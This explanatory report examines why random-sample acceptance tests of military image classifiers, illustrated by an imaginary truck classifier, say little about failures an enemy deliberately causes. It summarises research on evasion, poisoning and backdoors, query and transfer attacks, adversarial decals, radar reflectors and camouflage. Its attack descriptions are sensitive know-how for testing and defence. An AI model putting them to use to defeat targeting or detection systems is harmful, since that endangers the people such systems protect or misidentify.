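# Adversarial failures of military AI and the limits of reliability estimates from random test samples

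## How acceptance tests estimate reliability and what an enemy changes

Adversarial failures of military AI are errors that an enemy deliberately causes by changing what a system senses, the data it learned from or the software it runs. A weapon has to pass an acceptance test before a buyer takes delivery of it or fields it. For software that learns from examples, the core of that test is often the error rate on a random sample of ordinary inputs. This usual way of judging reliability is poorly suited to adversarial failures because an enemy does not pick inputs at random.

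Testers rely on samples because they cannot read a neural network the way they read ordinary code. Nobody knows what each of its many numbers means, so a tester who finds a mistake cannot trace it to a faulty line and fix it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concludes that test results for these systems make sense only as statistics. The US Department of Defense's testing manual, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists among the field's open problems that performance in untested scenarios is unknown when a system has black-box components.

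### An imaginary truck classifier

Suppose a guided weapon carries a camera and a classifier, a program that labels each truck it sees as military or civilian. The weapon attacks only the trucks it labels military. This system is imaginary but plausible. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine.

Two kinds of classifier error count as failures here. A false positive is a civilian truck labeled as military, and the weapon may kill its driver. A false negative is a military truck labeled as civilian, which lets a legitimate target drive on. An enemy may want either error, since false negatives protect its own trucks and false positives use up expensive weapons or turn a strike into an atrocity.

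### From clean trials to a failure rate

The test estimates the natural error rate, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong when nobody has chosen or altered them to cause failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a precise version of this rate, the share of wrong responses when the model receives an endless series of random inputs, each appearing as often as it does in the world.

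A tester can run only a finite series of trials. The tester first specifies the expected conditions (region, season, altitude and camera type), then draws truck images from them at random, so that each kind of image appears in the test about as often as it will in use. People who know what each truck was label the images, the classifier gives its answers, and the tester counts the mismatches. From that count, the tester calculates the failure rate and a confidence bound, which is an upper limit on the failure rate that allows for chance in which images were drawn. The failure rate and its bound together are called a random-sample estimate.

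When there are no mismatches the arithmetic is short. If the true failure rate is p, one random trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a run of n clean trials to be improbable, with a chance of at most some small α, for any classifier whose failure rate is p or worse. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives the zero-failure formula:

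n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To support a failure rate of at most 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a failure (the formula gives 298.07). To support a rate of at most 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 (the formula gives 2,994.2). *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) uses the same formula and gets the same two numbers for car detectors that work from laser scans.

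The truck classifier has passed 2,995 trials without a failure, so its maker can state with 95% confidence that the classifier fails at most 0.1% of the time. The 95% describes the test procedure. A classifier with a true failure rate above 0.1% would pass 2,995 trials in a row less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that this particular classifier has a 95% chance of meeting the 0.1% limit.

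After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this to an extreme target, one failure in a billion, which requires three billion clean runs. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than showing a lower failure rate. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the truck test from 2,995 trials to 4,603, whereas showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If one failure occurs, supporting the same 0.1% bound at 95% confidence takes roughly 4,700 trials.

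The headline figure also combines the two types of error. If one image in ten shows a civilian truck, only about 300 of the 2,995 trials test for the error that kills civilians. For civilian trucks alone, the clean record supports a limit of about 1%, which is ten times weaker than the figure in the maker's brochure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens when testers log failures without their type. With a clean record, the missing detail did not change the number of trials their model required. After a single failure it mattered a good deal, and an assessor who did not know the type could be too optimistic.

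### The three assumptions

The formula is uncontroversial elementary probability, but people can dispute whether a given test meets its three assumptions: that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in use, that trials are independent, and that the system stays the same.

A distribution here means the mix of situations and how often each occurs. Wiesbrock gives a toy example of how the wrong mix can make a test misleading. A program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester measures 94% accuracy on 900 cats and 100 dogs, and another measures 86% on 900 dogs and 100 cats. Both count correctly, but the program scores 90.7% on the actual ratio of dogs to cats in Germany.

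Real detectors show the same effect without any enemy. Patel and Jung used clear-weather driving scenes to tune a cut-off for rejecting doubtful detections, then applied it unchanged to rainy scenes. On average, 9% of the accepted detections in a frame were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain. The rainy scenes also differed in place and traffic, so rain may not explain the whole rise. Their statistical guarantee held only for data like that used to tune the cut-off, and the truck classifier's 0.1% has the same limit.

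The assumption that trials are independent also fails, and this is harder to notice. One of Patel and Jung's two datasets has 6,019 test frames, but they come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The frames are half a second apart, and neighbouring frames show the same cars from nearly the same position. Even a 1% limit requires 299 independent trials, which is more than the number of scenes. If the maker of the truck classifier had taken its 2,995 images on 60 flights, the number of independent trials might be closer to 60, and 60 clean trials support a limit of only about 5%. The example favours the maker by assuming 2,995 separate encounters. Salako and Muhammad, who also assume independent trials, concede that for successive decisions of a vehicle's software the assumption is "only approximate, at best".

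The last assumption is that the system in use is the same one that was tested. The 2,995 trials tested one version of the classifier with one kind of camera. Retraining produces a different classifier. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that US scientific academies wrote for the Air Force, points out that even an update to the sensor's software can shift the data that reach the model.

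### How an enemy breaks them

In peacetime these assumptions mostly fail by accident, and more careful sampling often fixes the problem. An enemy deliberately makes them fail and keeps looking for where doing so gives the greatest advantage.

The enemy's simplest method is to choose which inputs the classifier receives. If the classifier is weak at dusk, the enemy moves its trucks at dusk, and the mix of images in use no longer matches the mix in the test. In evasion, the enemy alters what a trained system senses so that it gives a wrong output, for instance by painting or draping a truck. An enemy can also build a decoy, which is an object or signal meant to pass for a real target. These methods all break the first assumption, and none requires access to anyone's computers. The National Academies treat attacks that use only camouflage and concealment, without breaching cyber security, as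 a separate research problem.

Interference with sensors also breaks the first assumption. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that a receiver cannot use it, and spoofing sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as real. If a false satellite signal leads the weapon to the wrong road, the weapon fails in a way that the 2,995 trials on truck images never tested. Interference also breaks the independence assumption, because one transmitter can affect every weapon in range at once.

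Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. It can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. If the poisoning happened before the acceptance test, the classifier in the test is identical to the one in the weapon, so the third assumption, that the system has not changed, still holds. The first assumption fails because the trigger is absent from the test images but present on the enemy's trucks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, that a backdoor attack requires the attacker to manipulate both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

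An enemy can break the third assumption by tampering with the system after the test, through a malicious update or the data used for a later retraining. An enemy who reaches the test data can also corrupt the sample itself, so that some operational scenarios are never properly tested.

Once the weapon is in use, the enemy sees which trucks survive. A crew that finds a trick repeats it and tells other crews, so the classifier increasingly receives inputs on which it fails, and failures come in runs. The weapon's owner notices, retrains the classifier and fields a new version, to which the old 2,995 trials no longer apply. This sequence is called the countermeasure cycle, and given enough time it breaks all three assumptions.

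### What the attacker knows and can change

How much damage an enemy can do depends partly on what it knows. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data, from black-box attacks, where it has little or none. In grey-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not the numbers it learned in training.

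In the black-box case, it matters a lot whether the attacker can send queries, meaning inputs it chooses and whose outputs it sees. Recent query methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An enemy that captured a working weapon could probably query the truck classifier. An enemy with neither access nor queries can still train a stand-in model on its own truck pictures, develop an attack against that model, and hope the attack also works on the real classifier. Such attacks often do work, which researchers call transfer.

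Experts disagree somewhat about how seriously a buyer should take the white-box case. Vassilev and colleagues defend studying it because it tests a system against the worst case. The National Academies judge that attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections, but they acknowledge in the same chapter that an attack developed on a more accessible model may succeed against the protected one. Secrecy therefore seems more likely to raise attacker effort (the time, money, skill, access or number of attempts that a successful attack takes) than to prevent attacks altogether.

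Attackers may not need much sophistication either. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Web fraud is very different from combat, but it is one of the few areas where anyone has counted what real attackers do.

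A tester also has to define the allowed changes, the alterations that the tester assumes an attacker can make. Laboratory studies often allow only changes to pixel values that are too small for a person to notice. An enemy with a truck can use paint, netting and perhaps a radio transmitter. These changes are harder to get right than pixel edits because they have to work at different distances, from different angles and in different light. But they don't need to be subtle if no person checks the image before the weapon strikes.

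A figure about attacks means little unless the attacker and the allowed changes are stated. A red team, testers who play the enemy and try to make the system fail, can report an attack success rate, the share of attempts by a particular attacker or method that cause the intended failure. A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the output, but it does not cover changes outside that limit. The adversarial error rate is the share of inputs for which some allowed change makes the system fail, so it also depends on which changes are allowed. The truck classifier's 2,995 clean trials did not measure this rate.

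### What the estimate is still good for

The 2,995 trials still show directly whether a classifier often confuses ordinary trucks, which would make it unfit whatever the enemy does. Random samples can also reveal some attacks. The National Academies expect tests on held-out data, which developers keep out of training, to expose poisoning that lowers performance in general. They do not expect these tests to expose backdoors, because testing every possible trigger is intractable.

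The estimate also applies to encounters the enemy doesn't interfere with. Most civilian drivers have no reason to fool a weapon, so the error rate measured on unaltered civilian trucks indicates the danger to them, though the bound for that group may be nearer 1% than 0.1%. The measured rate no longer indicates that danger if the enemy disguises military trucks as civilian ones and the weapon's owner responds by loosening the classifier's criteria for a military truck.

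The method can also be used outside peaceful conditions. Patel and Jung argue that meeting a performance target in one condition counts as evidence for another only after a test in that second condition, and a buyer could apply this to attacks. The buyer could put a known type of netting on trucks, sample encounters with them at random and get a valid bound on reliability against that netting. The bound would not extend to a new type of netting, and the National Academies find that defences built against known attacks are not effective against novel ones.

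A buyer would normally use the estimate in an assurance argument, a structured case that links evidence to the claim that a system is good enough for a stated use. For the truck classifier, the estimate supports one claim in that argument, that this version of the software fails at most once in a thousand encounters under the conditions the test sampled and without interference.

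## Why a low error rate on random samples does not limit failures under attack

The truck classifier's natural error rate of 0.1% does not imply that an enemy would find it hard to fool, and a lower rate would not necessarily make it harder. Two classifiers with a natural error rate of 0.1% can have adversarial error rates of 0.1% and 100%, and ordinary training tends to produce classifiers near the 100% end of that range.

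### Average case and worst case

Let x be a truck image drawn at random from the expected conditions, and let L(x) be 1 if the classifier gets the image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The natural error rate N is a plain average:

N = average over x of L(x)

For the adversarial error rate A, let C be the set of allowed changes, and let c(x) be the image that results when the attacker applies change c. The attacker picks the worst change for each truck separately:

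A = average over x of [the largest L(c(x)) for any c in C]

Both rates average over trucks, but A counts a truck as a failure if there is even one bad paint pattern among millions of harmless ones.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compare three definitions of an error on an altered input. The classifier's answer can differ from its answer for the original input, from the correct answer for the altered input, or from the correct answer for the original input. The choice of definition hardly matters for paint, because a painted military truck is still a military truck and the classifier nearly always classified the unpainted one correctly.

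Doing nothing is normally one of the allowed changes, so the largest L(c(x)) is at least L(x) for every truck, and A is at least N. If doing nothing is the only option, the two rates are equal, as Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) note in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. A can be lower than N only when the attacker is forced to change something, which could happen if every enemy truck had to carry netting that happened to make trucks easier to recognise.

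So A is at least N. The acceptance test puts an upper bound on N, but this does not limit how high A can be.

### A failure next to every image

A hypothetical case shows how far the error rate on random samples can differ from the failure rate under attack. Suppose the classifier is always right, except that it misclassifies any truck when the last binary digits of 40 particular pixels' brightness values form one specific pattern. Each brightness value is between 0 and 255, and changing its last binary digit changes it by only 1, for example from 118 to 119.

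Camera noise makes these last digits behave roughly like coin flips, so N, the probability that an ordinary image contains the pattern, is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But an attacker who can edit pixels can put the pattern into any image with at most 40 edits, each changing a pixel's brightness by a single step that nobody would notice. A is therefore 100% for that attacker, yet three billion random trials would have a 99.7% chance of producing no failures.

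The same method gives any value of A in between. For example, if the flaw operates only in daylight images, which make up 60% of the images, A is 60% and N is even smaller.

This flaw would have to be built deliberately, but ordinary training produces a similar gap between performance under random changes and performance under attack. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same network design in different ways on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For one version, they added random noise to the training images. It classified 94.17% of unaltered test images correctly. When those correctly classified images were randomly changed by up to 3% of the brightness range per pixel, its answers stayed correct 99.12% of the time. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of automated attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. Another version, trained on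 deliberately attacked images, stayed correct under 99.63% of the random changes and had 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. Testing with random changes alone would have shown a difference of only about half a percentage point between the two networks.

### An attacker who simply keeps trying

The crudest attack needs no knowledge of the classifier. The attacker makes random variants of one truck, with different mud, netting or parking angles, until one of them works. If each variant independently causes a failure with probability p, the chance that at least one of k variants does so is:

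1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.001, an enemy who tries k = 1,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure. With k = 2,995, the length of the acceptance test, the chance is 95%, because the zero-failure formula behind the test also gives the enemy's chance of finding a failure.

The p in this formula is the failure rate among variants of one truck, whereas the acceptance test measured the failure rate across different trucks. Suppose one truck in a thousand fails in every variant and the rest never fail. The average failure rate is still 0.1%, but the attacker can't cause failures on more than 0.1% of trucks, however many variants they try.

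Real classifiers lie between these extremes. For Zhang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network, an average of 2.36% of random variants caused a failure. Putting that average into the formula gives a 91% chance of success after 100 tries. But for 89.82% of the images, at most 1% of variants failed, which caps the success rate over all images at about 67% for the same number of tries. When p differs between trucks, using the average always overstates how often blind search succeeds. The attacker also has to find out which variant worked.

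Some researchers think A is too strict, because a truck counts as a failure if the classifier gets even one variant in a million wrong. Zhang and colleagues say it is more practical to measure the share of random changes that a classifier withstands, since many applications only need to keep the risk below a threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a measure between the average and the worst case, which tolerates failure on a small proportion of changes. Tolerating some failures seems right for vibration, dust or sensor noise. It is much less convincing against an enemy who can retry, since a 0.1% chance of failure per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand independent attempts.

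### Why directed search does far better

An attacker who knows the model can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker pushes the classifier's score towards the wrong label. The attacker then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that does so, recalculates and repeats.

Suppose each pixel in a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can shift the score by the same small amount. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the net effect is typically about 100 times that of one pixel (the square root of 10,000). If an attacker makes every pixel shift the score in the same direction, the effect is 10,000 times that of one pixel. This is about 100 times the typical random effect, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

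Trying more random changes makes up very little of this difference. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, where the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. If the failures begin behind a flat boundary at distance d, a change of length d directed at the boundary reaches it. A random change ten times as long typically moves only about 0.1d towards or away from the boundary, so reaching it would take a deviation of ten standard deviations, which has odds of roughly one in 10²³.

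Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated the gap between error rates on random samples and failures under attack on a task simple enough to analyse exactly. They trained a small neural network on 50 million random points to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million more random points, which by the 3/n rule supports an error rate on random points below about 1.5 in ten million. They then ran a directed search from random points on the inner sphere. The search never left that sphere, so every point it visited was a legitimate input with the same correct label. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere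 was 1.25 apart.

A simpler network in the same study shows where such errors come from. In effect, it squares each of the 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned weight, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 weights were outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the natural error rate at about one in 10²⁰. In a random point no coordinate dominates, so weights that are too high and too low average out. A directed search moves the point towards an axis with a bad weight, so that weight dominates the total and the others no longer offset its error.

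When the same network was trained on 50 million points, each used only once, it learned every weight correctly and had no adversarial errors. The natural error rates of the fragile and perfect versions differ by about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small for any acceptance test to detect. In another run, the network started with perfect weights and continued ordinary training. Its average training score improved, but after 1,000 steps a directed search could find errors again. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that optimising average performance can make worst-case performance worse.

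### Rare failures cannot all be remote

Under Gaussian noise, the few remaining failures cannot all be far from the inputs that matter. This follows from a classical theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies to image classifiers.

Start with an image and add Gaussian noise of size σ, meaning that each pixel changes by an independent random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy images that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose μ is below one half. Then, for any classifier at all:

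median distance from a noisy image to the nearest failure ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For μ = 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −3.09, so at least half of the noisy images lie within 3.09σ of a failure. A typical noise vector in n dimensions has length σ√n, which is 100σ for the 10,000-pixel image. The classifier withstands 99.9% of random changes of this length, but for at least half of the resulting images, a further change about 32 times shorter would cause a failure.

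This is because noise has size σ along any single direction, however many dimensions there are. For a given μ, the failures are as far as possible from the typical noisy image when they fill everything beyond a flat boundary. Any other arrangement, such as many small pockets, puts them at least as close. With a flat boundary, only the noise in the direction towards it matters. The other 9,999 directions add length to the noise without bringing the image closer to a failure.

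*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a fuller form of the theorem, which covers more than the median. If the failures have probability Φ(a), then the points within ησ of a failure have probability at least Φ(a + η). For a failure rate of one in a thousand, a is −3.09, so at least half of random points lie within 3.09σ of a failure and at least 99.9% lie within 6.18σ. Cutting the failure rate in noise, μ, from one in a thousand to one in a billion raises the upper limit on the median distance only from 3.09σ to 6.00σ.

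### How far the theorem reaches

An acceptance test does not measure μ. The truck classifier's 0.1% comes from varied photographs of trucks, which differ in weather, viewpoint and load rather than by independent noise in every pixel, so a buyer cannot convert it into a distance of 3.09σ. The theorem also requires a positive failure rate, and Gilmer and colleagues' perfect network shows that zero is possible, at least on an easy problem. Networks that classify photographs are far from zero. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images and got 99.9% accuracy on the training images, but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

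A subtler gap is that the theorem covers noisy images, while the image of the enemy's truck starts clean. The clean image is at the centre of the noise distribution, far from a typical noisy image. Suppose the classifier failed on exactly the 0.1% of noisy images with the longest noise vectors. A typical noisy image would then be about 2σ from a failure, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be about 102σ away, so no small change to it could cause a failure.

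So only measurement can show whether clean images are also close to failures. Ford and colleagues found that for most of their test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. In a photograph of a panda, for instance, noise of length 31.4 led the classifier to answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246 from the clean picture, and a directed search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at 0.024. The exception was a network that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, which had become more robust to small changes without improving in noise. No theorem guarantees the link between noise and attacks on clean images, but it was a strong empirical pattern in the networks Ford and colleagues studied.

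Other theorems do cover clean inputs, but they assume particular distributions of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) treats images as points in a cube, with each pixel running from 0 to 1. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate its main bound. An image of a given class is either already wrong or within distance ε of a different label with probability at least:

1 − U·exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

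U is the highest density of the class anywhere in the cube, where a density of 1 means an even spread. The bound also assumes that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class. If U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%, and in 10,000 dimensions a distance of 1 is a typical change of only 1% of the brightness range per pixel. But once U exceeds about 145, the bound at that distance is below zero and therefore uninformative. A class spread evenly over half of the range in every pixel would have a U of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

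Real images appear to be concentrated in this way. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that robust classifiers exist when each class is concentrated strongly enough, but the proof gives no general method for building them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured real image classes at increasing resolutions and found that the share of the space they occupy shrinks exponentially, contrary to what most of the impossibility theorems assume. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. Forcing one specific wrong label was only modestly harder than forcing any wrong label, and that difference in difficulty also shrank. The study leaves open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks explains these results. For a buyer, a sharper camera may lower the natural error rate but make directed attacks easier.

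Prescott and colleagues estimated how robust an imperfect classifier could be if the distribution of the data were the only obstacle. For CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, their estimate was above 93%. They did not produce a classifier that reaches this level, but the estimate is strong evidence against the view that geometry alone makes image classifiers vulnerable to attack. The isoperimetric result is better read as a reason why a low error rate gives no protection by itself, and it does not rule out classifiers trained to resist attack.

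### What robust training achieves

Adversarial training is the most widely used of these methods. For each training image, the developer runs a directed search for the most harmful allowed change, then adjusts the network to answer correctly on the altered image. This is meant to reduce A, whereas ordinary training is meant to reduce N.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the results under fixed conditions. It scores models with AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks, and also accepts outside attacks tailored to a particular defence (*RobustBench*, 2021). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, when its newest model dated from 2024, so the figures below are current for the leaderboard but may lag behind what developers can now do. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of ordinary photographs.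 Attacks may change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps in the two CIFAR tasks and up to 4 in ImageNet.

| Task and model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 |
| CIFAR-10, top-ranked robust model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |
| CIFAR-100, top-ranked robust model | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 |
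| ImageNet, most robust model | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.68 |

The two CIFAR-10 rows matter most for acceptance testing. On unaltered images, the ordinary model errs 5.22% of the time and the robust one 6.32%, so a buyer who ranked them by a random-sample estimate would choose the ordinary model. Under attack, the ordinary model fails on every image, while the robust one fails on about 26%. This robust model is the top entry and far from typical, since by Bunzel's count the 98 robust models for this task average 53.44% under attack.

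Making a model robust to attack lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained model of the same design and found that the robust ones were 8.5 points less accurate on average. This loss is serious for a weapon, because the extra mistakes would include misidentifying civilian trucks. Whether the added robustness is worth it depends partly on how often the enemy interferes.

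The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a successful attack proves that a failure exists, but an unsuccessful one may just have been too weak. One RobustBench model's measured accuracy under attack fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers used attacks developed on a related model. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews a study that retested more than 50 published defences with AutoAttack. Accuracy was lower than the developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. *AUTO-ART* also describes a comparison of 16 models against nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind, accuracy fell below random guessing, even for models with respectable average accuracy.

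The leaderboard scores may also be too low for a defender with a reliable tampering detector. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites critics who find that AutoAttack alters images enough to make the tampering easy to detect. The paper's own tests used a milder attack because AutoAttack pushes nearly every model without robust training below 10% accuracy. The scores cover only small pixel edits, so they do not apply to paint or netting.

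## Camouflage, altered markings and decoys

An enemy usually cannot edit the images inside the weapon, so to fool the truck classifier it has to change the truck or put something else on the road for the camera to photograph.

### From a computer to a painted truck

The enemy rarely has the real classifier, so it develops its attack on a stand-in model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured how much less effective this makes the attack. The target was a small network that labelled 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the network, cut this to 8%. An attacker who had to gather separate training images and guessed the network's design wrongly still cut it to 18%. This was a digital test on a weak network, but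 it suggests that keeping a model secret gives only modest protection.

The attacker then has a computer search for a pattern that lowers the stand-in's confidence across many simulated views of the truck. Using one pattern for every view is a real handicap. The adversarial error rate A assumes that the attacker can pick a new change for each image, whereas a painted truck looks the same to every camera that passes. If C is again the set of allowed changes and L is 1 for a failure, the rate for a fixed pattern is:

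P = average over trucks of [the largest value, for any c in C, of the average of L over views of that truck with change c]

P is never larger than A for the same allowed changes, because a single pattern chosen for all views can't be more effective than patterns chosen separately for each view.

An adversarial decal tailored to a single image can succeed far more often than one designed for general use. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a two-metre decal on vehicles seen from above. The attacker had full knowledge of the target, SegFormer-B0, a network that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When each of 24 images had its own printable decal, the attack succeeded on all 24. A single printable decal designed for every vehicle and view succeeded on 41.7% of the same images. A decal made for one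 particular truck would presumably have a success rate between these two.

Distance, angle and light weaken the pattern further. As a camera climbs, each pixel covers more ground and averages away the fine detail. In the same simulation, the single decal worked on 69.1% of vehicles viewed from 19 to 30 metres up and on 3.6% viewed from 50 to 63 metres. Its success rate fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day mattered less, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

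A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, but testers can't assume that this limit will weaken the attack. When Shrestha and colleagues restricted the decal to colours they had measured from a real printer, the attack got stronger on three of six networks of this type.

### Tests on vehicles and ships

Four recent experiments cover different sensors and targets. Shrestha and colleagues put their printed decal on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed the models from above, at distances scaled to real flight heights. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patterns onto the roofs of cars in aerial pictures.

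In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated metal reflectors on and around military vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. SAR builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) digitally added patterns to the hulls of uncrewed attack boats seen from shore.

The results use different measures. Mean average precision (mAP) is a score out of 100% that combines finding objects with labelling them correctly.

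| Experiment | Target model | Attacker's knowledge | Setting | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet vehicle detector | Full | Physical, model vehicles | 21 of 21 detected | 21 of 21 detected |
| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3 car detector | Full | Digital | mAP 56.2% | mAP 6.0% |
| Lemeire and colleagues | AConvNet radar classifier | Full | Simulated | 99.6% correct | About 31% correct |
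| Reifschneider | Shore-camera boat detector | Full, partial or none | Digital | All detected, by selection | At least 71% detected |

The only physical test in the table is also the only one in which the attack never worked, but it is small. With zero successes in 21 attempts, the buyer's zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of 13.3% on the attack's success rate, so the test can't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1% for near-vertical views. The 21 photographs came from only seven camera positions, and if each position counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 35%. The attack did succeed once in the session, but that success wasn't counted because it came from closer than the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

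In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues (2021) fixed printed patterns to three real cars or laid them on the ground around the cars, then filmed from a tall building and a drone. The detector's confidence score fell to between 20% and 75% of its original value, depending on the car, the light and the placement. Patterns around the car worked better than roof patterns in digital tests but worse outdoors, so digital tests may rank attacks differently from field trials.

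A tester also needs to know how much of the damage comes from the search for an effective pattern. In Woo and Lee's test, a random pattern of the same size already cut mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, attacks made detectors lose 2.9% to 6.8% of vehicles, and a plain decal of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of that loss. The distinction matters more to a buyer deciding which defence to pay for than to an enemy, who can use a plain sheet if it works.

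In a simulated attack on a radar classifier, four reflectors at positions chosen by a search turned 69.1% of the classifier's correct answers into wrong ones, even though the attacker didn't know which direction the radar would look from. Reflectors at random positions did so for only 7.4%. A buyer who tried a few random arrangements would therefore conclude that reflectors were a minor nuisance. However, the simulation left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector, and Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on synthetic aperture radar (SAR).

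### Ordinary camouflage

Camouflage can make a detector less accurate even when it wasn't designed against that detector. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at the Dutch research organisation TNO on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. They tested it on real photographs of seven vehicle types, mostly taken close up and at ground level. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6% on bare vehicles and 56.8% on camouflaged ones. Branches and leaves lowered it most, to 54.1%, compared with 60.4% for netting.

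The crews who put up this camouflage knew nothing about the detector. The vehicles mostly stayed plainly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The truck classifier would face a similar problem if the enemy threw netting over its trucks, and 2,995 clean trials on bare trucks would not have revealed it.

Stein and colleagues recovered part of the loss by retraining on pictures to which an image generator had added camouflage. This raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9% and left the score on bare vehicles about the same. On multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the generator drew badly, the score fell from 75.4% to 70.9%. The results varied too much between training runs to say that retraining did harm, but it clearly didn't help the way it had with branches and netting.

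Russia may have found an even cheaper method. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to protect against drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained them differently, saying that image-recognition models have trouble identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

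Some missiles compare what their camera sees with a stored picture of the target, and tyres would disturb that match too. Moore gave no detection rates, so it is unclear how well the tyres worked. It is also unclear whether Russia chose them to fool such systems. The tyres should interest a buyer either way, because the classifier would fail on such an aircraft even if nobody meant to fool it.

### When the label is right and the weapon is wrong

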